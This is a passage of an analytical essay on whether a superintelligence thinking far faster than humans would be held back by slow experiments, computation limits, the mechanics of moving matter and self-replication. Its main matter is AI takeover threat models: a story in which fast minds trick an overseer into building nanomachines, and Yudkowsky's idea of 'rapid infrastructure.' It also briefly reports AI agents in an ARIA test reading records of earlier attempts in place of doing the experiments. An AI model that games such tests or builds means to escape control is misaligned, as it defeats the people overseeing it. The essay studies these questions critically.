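Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a short story with an argument in the middle, appeared a few months before Kelly's post. In the story, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that makes sense only from Earth. They stop after a month and a half, having delivered about four million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture, and ten years later a second picture arrives. The pictures are frames of a video from a world with more dimensions than ours, whose inhabitants seem to be running our universe as a simulation.

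Humanity, which in this story has an average IQ of 140, works out much of the aliens' physics from the first few frames. Thousands of years later, the aliens are still trying to teach people the word "rock". Eventually people talk the aliens into granting internet access, read a handful of their physics papers, and work for about a century on the alien equivalent of protein folding. People then send orders to alien laboratories and persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. By then, half a billion years have passed for humanity in the three days since the aliens began talking to it, so humanity is running about 60 billion times faster.

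The story contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that a mind can work out how a world operates from very little data. The other is that a fast mind that has only slow tools can use them to make fast tools.

Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He argues that one bit of information can, at best, eliminate half of the remaining possibilities on average, weighted by their probability. Suppose a theory takes 8,000 bits to write down, and a reasoner therefore initially gives it a probability of 1 in 2^8,000. If every bit of evidence doubled its odds, about 8,000 bits would make it a serious contender, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which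 considers every hypothesis a computer could run and favours simpler ones. No real computer could do this, but he uses it to show how far human scientists fall short of the limit.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied that most of the bits in a picture are no help. They repeat one another, or they concern the colour of the apple. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre, and a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To detect such a force in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of around 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A webcam can show that apples accelerate downwards, but this would also happen in a spaceship with its engine on. It would also happen in a computer animation, and titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple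 and some grass in the post are computer-generated, with no law of gravity behind them.

Yudkowsky's literal claim is only that the theory would be on the list of hypotheses. That seems possible, since a mathematician could write down the equations with no data. But the list would include countless rivals, and the apple wouldn't help to choose among them. As titotal establishes, that choice takes particular measurements, often from equipment built for the purpose. A real AI would start with several centuries of such measurements and Einstein's papers, so titotal's objection matters mainly for questions that existing records don't answer.

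The claim about tools depends on chemistry and engineering, specifically on whether proteins from a vial could really build such machines and how many attempts that would take. In the story the first delivery works. If it had failed, humanity might have had to wait another alien day, or about 170 million years, which it could have spent asleep. That would have given the aliens one more day to notice that something odd was going on.

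### Amodei's five limits

Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would hold it back, much as an economist might ask what holds back an air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes. He lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last. A cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
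- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
- People impose constraints, through laws on clinical trials, for example, or through reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws forbid some things altogether, such as travelling faster than light.

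Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to gradually find ways around many of them. He treats only physical laws as absolute. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator, or help redesign clinical trials.

The limit that chaos places on prediction loosens very slowly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days. The constraints that people impose could disappear quickly or never, because they depend on what people will accept. Amodei also assumes that the AI respects these constraints. An AI willing to break laws or harm people would face fewer of them.

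Amodei bases his optimism about biology on the discovery of new tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. His reasons are that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. These are the impressions of one former biologist whose company sells AI, and they concern discovering tools more than using them. Ten new gene editors a year would help biologists greatly, but they would still have to wait for edited cells to grow.

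### Substitutes for an experiment

A research project takes at least as long as the number of experiments it must run one after another, multiplied by the length of each. *If Anyone Builds It* lists ways in which more thinking could reduce the number of experiments or shorten them.

The easiest way to avoid a new experiment is to find the answer in existing observations. Scientists are wary of this, because it is easy to adjust a theory until it fits data they have already seen. The physicists in *That Alien Message* guard against this by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture, then checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A fast mind could do the same with any large archive. But it can't recover a measurement that nobody took, and no archive records what a newly invented molecule does to a human liver.

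Sometimes a quicker test is just as reliable. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by checking the clocks on satellites, instead of waiting for an eclipse. It would have had to develop spaceflight first. Quick tests are often less reliable when the question is how long something will last. Engineers can heat a plastic to age it faster and test whether it will last thirty years, but first somebody has to establish that heat ages it in the same way as time does.

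Many rough tests run at once can also replace one careful test. Averaging a hundred independent measurements cuts the random error to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. For example, testing a drug on a thousand cultures of mouse cells may give consistent results that don't hold for people.

Parallel tests can even replace tests that researchers would normally run one after another. Suppose the right setting for a machine is one of a million, and each test shows only whether a setting is too high or too low. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range at each step takes about 20 rounds. Testing 999 evenly spaced settings at once narrows the range to a thousandth of its size, and a second batch of 999 finds the right setting. If each round takes a week, the parallel method takes two weeks instead of 20, but it needs about 100 times as many tests.

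This works because the experimenters can list every possibility beforehand, which they can't do when the first result reveals something nobody had thought of. Some steps also have to be done in order. For example, biologists can't test anything on a new strain of mice until they have bred it.

A fast thinker could also change many things in a single batch of tests and work out afterward which change had which effect. Twenty ingredients that can each go into a mixture or stay out make about a million possible mixtures. If the effects simply add up and the measurements are precise, 21 well-chosen mixtures are enough to measure every effect. If the ingredients can alter one another's effects in any way, it would have to test all of the roughly one million mixtures. Engineers already work like this when experiments are expensive. They pack a space probe with instruments they can control from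 Earth, so that they can test new ideas without a new launch, though the original trip can still take years (*Cassini* took almost seven to reach Saturn).

A more ambitious idea is to build something that does the experiments faster. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical bacterium that makes a whole range of drugs from one order, or that takes instructions by radio from an AI instead of from laboratory staff. That would remove the delays from shipping and handling, which can be most of the wait, but the bacterium would still need time to grow. Somebody would also have to develop it using the existing, slow methods.

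Its real example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The example does show people finding and removing a bottleneck, but only after more than a decade.

The last substitute for an experiment is to build something that works whichever theory is right. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, engineers did this with GPS satellites, which they programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Providing for two possibilities is easy, but a project with six uncertain steps and ten plausible answers at each has a million combinations, and a device that handles all of them may be impossible to build. Testing the steps in order would need far fewer designs, but it would mean waiting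 for test results again.

### What calculation can't reach

Calculation ought to suit a fast mind best, because it speeds up along with the mind. Physicists have the equation they need for ordinary matter, the Schrödinger equation. It describes how electrons behave, and so, in principle, almost everything about a material, but it is hard to solve.

A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have. It sets the colour of an LED and helps determine whether a material will work in a transistor. Calculating it exactly requires tracking all the electrons jointly, because they affect one another. On a grid of only ten points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two have a million combinations of positions. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and therefore 10^84 combinations, more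 than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore approximate. A cheap method treats the electrons as an even soup, and its computing time grows with the cube of their number. It often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A better method, known as GW, takes time that grows with the fourth power. In a comparison from 2006 even a full GW calculation missed by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. If the cheap method needs a minute for 100 electrons, the times grow roughly like this:

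| Electrons | Cheap method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Raw speed helps little. With GW, a computer 10,000 times faster could handle only ten times as many electrons, because the computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons. With the exact method, it could handle only one more electron.

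All this describes known methods, and a superhuman mathematician might find better ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a precedent. It learned from the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins that biologists had measured over several decades, instead of solving the Schrödinger equation. Protein folding was part of the scenario that Kelly mocked in 2008, and predicting the shape of a single protein is now routine. He could fairly answer that those decades of laboratory work made the prediction possible.

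A calculation also has to start from the right facts. An engineer can't use the band gap of pure silicon to predict how a particular piece with unknown impurities will behave, so somebody has to measure the piece. Materials researchers use a rough calculation to reject most of their candidates and a better one to narrow down the rest, then make and test the few that remain. Faster computers let them start with a longer list and may spare them many failures in the laboratory, but the researchers still have to do the final tests there.

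### Better minds or better instruments

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith discusses sceptics who go further than Kelly and doubt that intelligence can improve much beyond the human level. One of them, the AI researcher François Chollet, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which yields little past some point. Machines will have more speed and memory, Chollet says, but people can mostly get those from external tools. The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections, because too much of the outcome is chance.

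On this view, superhuman results come mostly from equipment. Galileo found Jupiter's moons because he had a telescope, not because he was cleverer than earlier astronomers. But somebody had to think of the telescope. The oldest known lens, from Assyria, dates from about 2,700 years ago, so people had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone combined them to look at the sky. They also needed better glass, and we can't easily say how much of the delay was due to the glass and how much to nobody having had the idea.

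Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that machine thought isn't limited to the human level. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years. This required no instruments or new data, because a proof is enough to settle a mathematical question. Smith also suspects that some natural phenomena follow regular patterns too complicated for a person to state, as human language seems to, and that AI could learn to use them. If so, an AI with more intelligence or memory would learn more from the same observations. But language models learned the patterns of language from an enormous amount of text, and somebody would have to collect the equivalent data for turbulence or plasma.

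### General relativity as a test case

Both sides often cite Einstein. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as general relativity predicted. *If Anyone Builds It* counts this as an eight-year wait for a test, and argues that the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained an old observation about Mercury's orbit, which shifts 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts.

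The history mostly supports this. Einstein's first prediction for starlight, in 1911, was only about half the correct value. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of the theory gave 18 arcseconds for Mercury. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43. Nobody needed a new experiment to tell a bad draft from a good one, because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit, but that measurement had taken decades of telescope observations. We also remember relativity because it succeeded. Amodei's particle physicists have ingenious theories too, but no comparable measurement to test them against.

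In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed turning the example into an experiment. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity. Hassabis meant this as a test of general intelligence, but it would also test whether thought can replace new data. The test is fairly generous, because the model would only have to finish a theory that was already well under way. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and the geometry he needed was half a century old.

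Several groups have begun training models on historical text. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, describes the results so far. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of the time it failed, and its answers resembled the physics of the period but showed no sign of understanding.

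Hla's model is tiny, however. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* puts it at 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, against an estimated trillion or more for GPT-4. A modern model of that size would probably struggle with relativity even after reading about it, so the failure is weak evidence of what a leading model could do. The occasional success is hard to interpret too. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, says he trained it specifically to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. So someone who knew the answers had already picked out the anomalies that mattered, and recognising those was a large part of the original achievement.

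With a larger model, the problem is that later material can get into the training data. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. 张 reports that its developers found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical archives contain wrong dates and stray modern material. If such a model produced a later theory, its developers would have to rule out that the training data described that theory.

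Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models will fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. He accepts that a model could derive the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks it couldn't come up with those assumptions. Too little data existed in Einstein's day for anyone to find them as a statistical pattern, and nobody can deduce a starting point. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains his distinction between choosing an explanation and inventing one. A doctor who matches symptoms to a disease chooses among known explanations, which language models can do, but Einstein had to invent an explanation that nobody had yet put into words.

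Zahavy thus agrees with Yudkowsky that a mind can learn a great deal from very little data, and denies only that language models can. One experiment seems to support him. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned a different, faulty law for each system instead of the one they shared. But that model was built to learn about orbits, so its failure doesn't show that a leading language model would fail too.

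A recent result in mathematics counts against Zahavy's view. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan himself called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, though he added that it had still combined ideas from the existing literature. Einstein did a good deal of that too, so the difference between him and the AI may be one of degree.

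ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has found a way to test AI scientists without letting them rely on discoveries already on record. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes putting AI agents into simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical rules, which they have to discover by experiment. Because no textbook contains the answers, even the latest models can be tested. In an account of the design two days later, ARIA (2026) reports that early on, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts, when these were within reach, instead of doing the experiments.

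## How fast matter can be moved

To run a physical experiment or put up a building, an AI has to move things. Some of the slowness of today's machinery comes from habit or cost, and better engineering could remove it. The rest comes from mechanics and depends mostly on the size of the moving parts and how far they travel.

### A hand a thousand times faster

Suppose a robot hand has to move half a metre, starting and finishing at rest. For a given force, the quickest way is to speed up steadily over the first half of the distance and brake equally hard over the second. If the distance is d and the time is t, each half covers d/2 in t/2, so the hand needs an acceleration of

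a = 4d/t²

A hand that moves half a metre in half a second, speeding up steadily to the midpoint and then slowing at the same rate, accelerates at 8 m/s², a little less than a falling stone. It reaches 2 metres a second at the midpoint.

A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would experience that reach as taking more than eight minutes. For the movement to feel as quick to it as ours does to us, the hand would have to finish in half a millisecond. Because the time is squared in the formula, the acceleration rises a million times:

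| Speed-up | Time for the reach | Acceleration | Peak speed | Energy per kilogram | Average power per kilogram while speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s | 2 J | 8 W |
| 10 | 50 ms | 800 m/s² | 20 m/s | 200 J | 8 kW |
| 100 | 5 ms | 80,000 m/s² | 200 m/s | 20 kJ | 8 MW |
| 1,000 | 0.5 ms | 8 million m/s² | 2 km/s | 2 MJ | 8 GW |

At a thousandfold speed-up, each kilogram of the hand would carry about half the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases, and the brakes would have a quarter of a millisecond to absorb it. The motors would need the output of several large power stations for every kilogram they move. A steel rod ten centimetres long, pulled from one end at this acceleration, would have to bear two or three times the stress that breaks the strongest steels. A carbon fibre might survive, so power is a bigger obstacle than the strength of materials. The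 air would also heat the hand, as it heats Gibberne's trousers in Wells's story.

A tenfold speed-up takes roughly as much power per kilogram as the best electric motors deliver, so engineers could probably build a very light arm that fast. Springs could store the energy from braking and return it for the next movement. But power rises with the cube of the speed-up factor, so each further tenfold increase in speed takes a thousand times as much power.

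### Why small machines are quick

The formula also includes distance. If the hand travels only half a millimetre in half a millisecond, it must accelerate at 8,000 m/s² and reaches 2 metres a second, the same peak speed as the ordinary hand. Its kinetic energy is again 2 joules per kilogram. A thousandfold speed-up therefore takes no extra energy per kilogram if the machine is a thousand times smaller and moves a thousandth as far.

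The engineer K. Eric Drexler generalised this in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical study of machines built atom by atom. His scaling laws, set out in Union College's teaching page *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, assume that a machine's materials bear the same stress at every size. If L is the machine's length, the force it can exert grows with its cross-section, L², and its mass grows with its volume, L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is proportional to 1/L. The time for a movement across the machine's own length is then proportional to L, and the speed of the movement doesn't depend on the machine's size. Animals show a similar pattern in how often they repeat a movement. A mosquito beats its wings hundreds of times a second, and a swan only a few times.

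Speed stays constant as a machine shrinks, so a tiny machine takes as long as a large one to cross a room. Shrinking it helps only if its work shrinks too. An arm a thousandth of the usual length moves a billionth of the mass at a time but does so a thousand times as often, so its throughput is a millionth of the large arm's. A billion such arms fit into the space of the large one, and together they handle a thousand times as much material in the same time. This is the basic reason to expect a factory full of tiny machines to be fast.

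Heat is one problem with such a factory, because mechanical power per unit of volume also grows as 1/L. Union College compares a car's gearbox with an imaginary device one nanometre across that pushes with a billionth of a newton at one metre a second. The gearbox transmits about 4 million watts per cubic metre, and the device would handle 10^18. A litre of these devices would handle about fifty times the power that humanity uses, so a designer would have to run them far more slowly or spread them out.

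Wear is another limit. Under the same scaling laws, a part that lasts a year in a metre-sized machine would last about 30 milliseconds in a nanometre-sized one. The real figure may be much better, because friction between a few atoms works differently from friction between large surfaces. But the laws' other predictions may also be wrong at this scale, because the laws come from large machines and break down at the scale of atoms, where quantum effects take over. They are most reliable for devices thousands of times larger than an atom, such as the silicon sensors that detect a phone's orientation.

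### Bodies for fast minds

The economist Robin Hanson has applied this kind of scaling to "ems", his name for software copies of particular human brains. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a message to a nanotechnology newsgroup, Hanson (1992) worked out how small a human-shaped body could be and still hold its own brain. He imagined shrinking a six-foot person and filling the skull with computer parts from Drexler's designs, half of them memory and half processors. He estimated that storing a brain's state takes 10^15 bits, which would require a body at least about 7 millimetres tall. Such a body would move 266 times faster than ours.

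The brain's heat is the main weakness. In a later version, described in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), the brain runs just fast enough to keep up with its body and gives off 16 watts. Hanson writes that such people "would glow like Tinkerbell". A body that size has about 27 square millimetres of skin, which would have to be at around 1,500 °C, hot enough to glow, to get rid of 16 watts by radiation alone. Hanson suggests that they might live underwater, or use larger, slower bodies with computers designed to waste less energy.

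In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for an emulated mind and matches it with a body about a millimetre tall, to which gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger. Dividing an adult's height by 1,000 gives 1.8 millimetres. A person who topples over hits the ground in a bit over half a second. A 1.8-millimetre body takes 19 milliseconds, which would feel like 19 seconds to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's.

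A millimetre-tall worker would see poorly and need help from larger eyes, because the wavelength of light doesn't shrink along with the eye. A pupil scaled down a thousand times is only five or six wavelengths of green light across, and diffraction would blur together anything less than about 13 degrees apart, a little more than the width of a fist at arm's length.

Most of Hanson's ems have no bodies and work in virtual offices, but distance still matters to them. Two ems running at 1,000 times human speed can talk without noticeable delay if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which is a tenth of a second to them. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres. The essay *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* points out that light needs 2/15 of a second to go round the Earth, which is a day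 and a half to minds a million times faster than ours. It raises the question of how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller ones.

Moving goods would take far longer than sending messages. An 18-minute van trip across a city would feel like more than twelve days to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects such delays to encourage very local production and discourage space travel.

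His reason for matching body to mind is that a human brain controls a body best when the body responds at the pace the brain expects. An AI that never had a human body needs this less. It could send a command to an ordinary-sized arm and do something else until the arm reached its target. The physics of small bodies still applies to it, but it can use large, slow bodies when a delay does little harm.

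### Dim light and sluggish motors

A fast mind also has to find out what its machines are doing. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the limits and risks of faster computing, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, writes that to fast sensors "the world is dim and noisy". If light of intensity I falls on a sensor that takes f readings a second, each reading collects only I/f of energy. Photons arrive at irregular moments, so a reading based on only a few of them depends mostly on chance.

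A sensor that receives a million photons a second and takes 100 readings a second collects 10,000 photons per reading, with random variation of about 1 percent. At 100,000 readings a second, it collects ten photons per reading, and the variation is over 30 percent. Averaging a thousand of the fast readings brings the variation back to about 1 percent, but takes as long as one slow reading. Sandberg suggests using more intense signals or sensors that respond to a wider range of signals. A fast machine can therefore see well in a brightly lit laboratory or by the light of its own laser, but less well at dusk.

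To a fast controller, the world is also sluggish. Sandberg measures the delay between a command and the response in processor cycles, and he prints it as 2L/vf, where L is the size of the actuator, v the speed of the signal and f the processor's frequency. The f is in the wrong place. A signal takes 2L/v seconds to go out and back, and the processor completes f cycles in each second, so the delay is

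2Lf/v cycles

Under the printed formula, faster processors would wait fewer cycles, which is the opposite of Sandberg's point. His fuller formula, which adds a term K for the actuator's sluggishness in responding, has the same error and should read (2/v + K)Lf.

If a processor running at a billion cycles a second controls a robot arm one metre long, a signal travelling at two thirds of the speed of light covers the length of the arm and back in 10 cycles. If the arm then takes a tenth of a second to respond, that adds 100 million cycles. For a machine this close to its processor, nearly all the delay comes from inertia rather than the signal's travel time.

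This gap could widen a good deal. Sandberg estimates that the switches in current computers are about 100,000 times slower than the limit for ordinary matter, beyond which the energy of switching would break chemical bonds. Signals already travel at or near the speed of light, so they can hardly get faster.

Beyond a certain point, faster computing improves the decision but doesn't make the action happen sooner. An airbag's controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. In other cases, the slowness of matter leaves a computer time to act. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, because a signal travels much faster than a wave through rock.

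### The falling teacup

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known description of a fast mind in a slow world. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", and a look of dismay forms just as slowly on the friend's face. Meanwhile, the mind can order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Milan's blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage.

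Bostrom's figure of "several hours" for the cup's fall is too long. A cup that falls one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about 1.25 hours to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. To seem like even three hours, the fall would have to be nearly six metres. The error doesn't affect his point.

Bostrom doesn't mention catching the cup. By the formula above, a hand half a metre away needs an acceleration of about 10 m/s² to get under it in 0.45 seconds, which a human arm can manage. A person who takes perhaps 0.2 seconds to react then needs more than three times that acceleration. A fast mind with an ordinary arm would therefore catch many cups that people drop, because it could use the whole fall to move the arm. But if it notices the cup only five centimetres above the carpet, the arm can't get there in time, even though the mind has nearly two subjective minutes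 before the cup lands.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom expects a speed superintelligence to cope with slow physical action partly by being "very tiny, or virtual". Virtual work moves almost nothing heavier than electrons, so it largely keeps pace with the mind. Physical work would require tiny manipulators, whose size can be calculated from Drexler's laws. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, an arm with a half-metre reach would have to shrink to 50 micrometres, about the thickness of a fine hair, to respond as quickly as our arms do for us. At a million times human speed, it would have to be half a micrometre long, smaller than most bacteria.

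A hair-sized arm can't lift a teacup or do much else that people would notice. A fast mind would need an enormous number of these arms to affect the large-scale world quickly.

### Rapid infrastructure

Yudkowsky's answer is that the small machines would make more of themselves. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls any means of manipulating the outside world quickly and on a large scale "rapid infrastructure". Like the humans in his story *That Alien Message*, the AI would use slow tools to build its first fast ones, and after that events would happen at the AI's pace.

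Yudkowsky's main candidate for fast tools is molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines that place individual atoms or molecules where a design requires them. Its basic operations would be fast because they are small, and exact parts would be readily available because atoms of the same kind are identical. He guesses that the change from slow tools to fast ones might take about a week once the AI has solved the design problem. He adds that an AI thinking a million times faster than a human would have over 19,000 subjective years in that week to think of something better.

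The chapter says little about how slow tools might delay progress, an objection that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses at length and finds partly right. Sensors and manipulators have improved more slowly than computers, so researchers who thought at computer speed would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands. Yudkowsky suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about limited telescope time.

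He replies that nobody had much reason to build faster hands while slow human brains were directing them. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests to him that thinking slows researchers more than their instruments do. Telescopes and particle accelerators, by contrast, work around the clock. But many laboratories close because people have to load the machines, and in biology laboratories the cultures keep growing overnight, so closing at night is weaker evidence than it looks.

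Yudkowsky also concedes that building new manipulators takes longer than writing new software, so waiting for them could slow an AI's growth considerably. He doubts the wait would be long by human standards. He pictures the AI as a fast civilisation in a box with slow internet access, putting all its effort into getting faster tools.

Yudkowsky wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow "very soon thereafter". AlphaFold can now predict the structures of single proteins, but molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. He could answer that AlphaFold didn't do this by thought alone, that predicting a natural protein's structure is easier than designing a new machine, and that he was describing what a superintelligence would do next. All of this is true, but we still don't know how long the remaining steps would take, and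 his one-week figure depends on that.

### The dispute over molecular machines

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that machines of this kind can't work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to hold them all would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atoms would bond to them. Drexler replied that cells already do something similar without fingers, since their ribosomes build proteins by joining molecules in the order set by genetic instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can build, and that living things make no steel or silicon chips.

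The ribosome shows that programmable molecular construction is possible, but not that anyone can build the hard, dry, general-purpose machinery in Drexler's designs. Later critics have concentrated on the engineering. In experiments, nested carbon tubes, which are some of the smoothest bearings known, seem to have far more friction than Drexler assumed. Heat makes every part of a tiny arm tremble, and the errors add up along its length. Simulations accurate enough to check a design are slow for the same reasons that band gaps are hard to calculate, and they cover only tiny fractions of a second. Someone would also have to build the first such machine without using another one.

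Defenders reply that these are limits on present methods, and that a far better designer might find a route people haven't thought of. Such a route may exist, but that is no reason to expect it to be short. The US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing systems would be. It recommended experiments, and nobody has built such a system since.

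In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has restarted progress towards advanced nanotechnology. But he also writes that AI is pivotal and physical technologies are secondary, so nanotechnology's prospects matter less than they might seem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, still lists nanotechnology as a danger, alongside bioweapons and drone swarms.

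Yudkowsky's general argument still holds if molecular nanotechnology turns out not to work, because anything small that copies itself quickly might serve as rapid infrastructure. But he would have to name something else that is both fast and versatile. Industrial machinery is versatile, but robots and factories take much longer to double in number. Living cells are the only small self-copying machines that anyone has seen work.

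### How fast living things multiply

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine built or proposed machines. The trend is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kilograms, seven months for a one-kilogram animal and three years for one that weighs a tonne. Individual species can be far from the line. For a 70-kilogram animal the formula gives about 20 months, and people take more than ten times as long.

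Being small speeds up living things less than it should speed up Drexler's machines. By his laws, a machine a thousand times shorter works a thousand times faster, but by this formula an animal a thousand times shorter reproduces only about 180 times faster. Freitas and Merkle suggest that the branching networks that carry food through a body explain the difference, and that machines without such networks might do better.

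They think molecular replicators might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, and put the time for a millionfold increase at 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. The second figure looks like an arithmetic slip, since a millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which would be 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. Both figures are hypothetical. They estimate that an assembler they had designed on paper would replicate at least a thousand times more slowly than a living thing of the same mass.

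Doubling also can't continue for long. At one doubling every 53 minutes, a single bacterium would become a tonne of bacteria in 60 doublings, or a little over two days. In a flask, growth usually stops within a day or so because the food runs out. A large colony has to bring in raw material and get rid of heat through its surface, and its volume grows faster than its surface does. The material also has to come from further away as the colony grows, and small machines travel no faster than large ones. Replicators that double every hour might therefore spread no faster than their supplies can reach them.

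## Economic models of fast thinking and slow production

Even if machines do most of the thinking, an economy still needs steel, power stations, chips and somebody to put them together. Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate how quickly such an economy could grow, and their answers differ widely. In one well-known model, accelerating automation leaves output 4 percent higher by 2040 than steady growth would. In another, physical output doubles about once a year. Both models treat production as a set of essential steps. They differ mainly in whether any step needs something that machines can't make more of.

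### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production says that if every part of a job is essential, excellent work on most parts can't make up for failure on one. Kremer named the theory after a rubber seal on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seal.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They model the economy's output as a combination of many tasks, from tilling soil to writing software. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels and gains nothing from a fifth. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited.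 Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, and in January 2026 they set it at 1/2.

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and everything else stays as it was. Let F be the output of that group, R the output of all other tasks, and Y total output. Then

Y^(−r) = a·F^(−r) + b·R^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, the F term's share of the right-hand side equals s, the share of all costs that goes on those tasks today. As F grows without limit, its term shrinks to nothing, and the right-hand side falls to 1 − s of its old value. Total output therefore rises by a factor of

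(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 1/2 this is 1/(1 − s), the ceiling in Amdahl's law with cost shares in place of time shares.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If it became free and unlimited overnight, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. The table shows how the result changes with σ and with the share of the economy that AI takes over.

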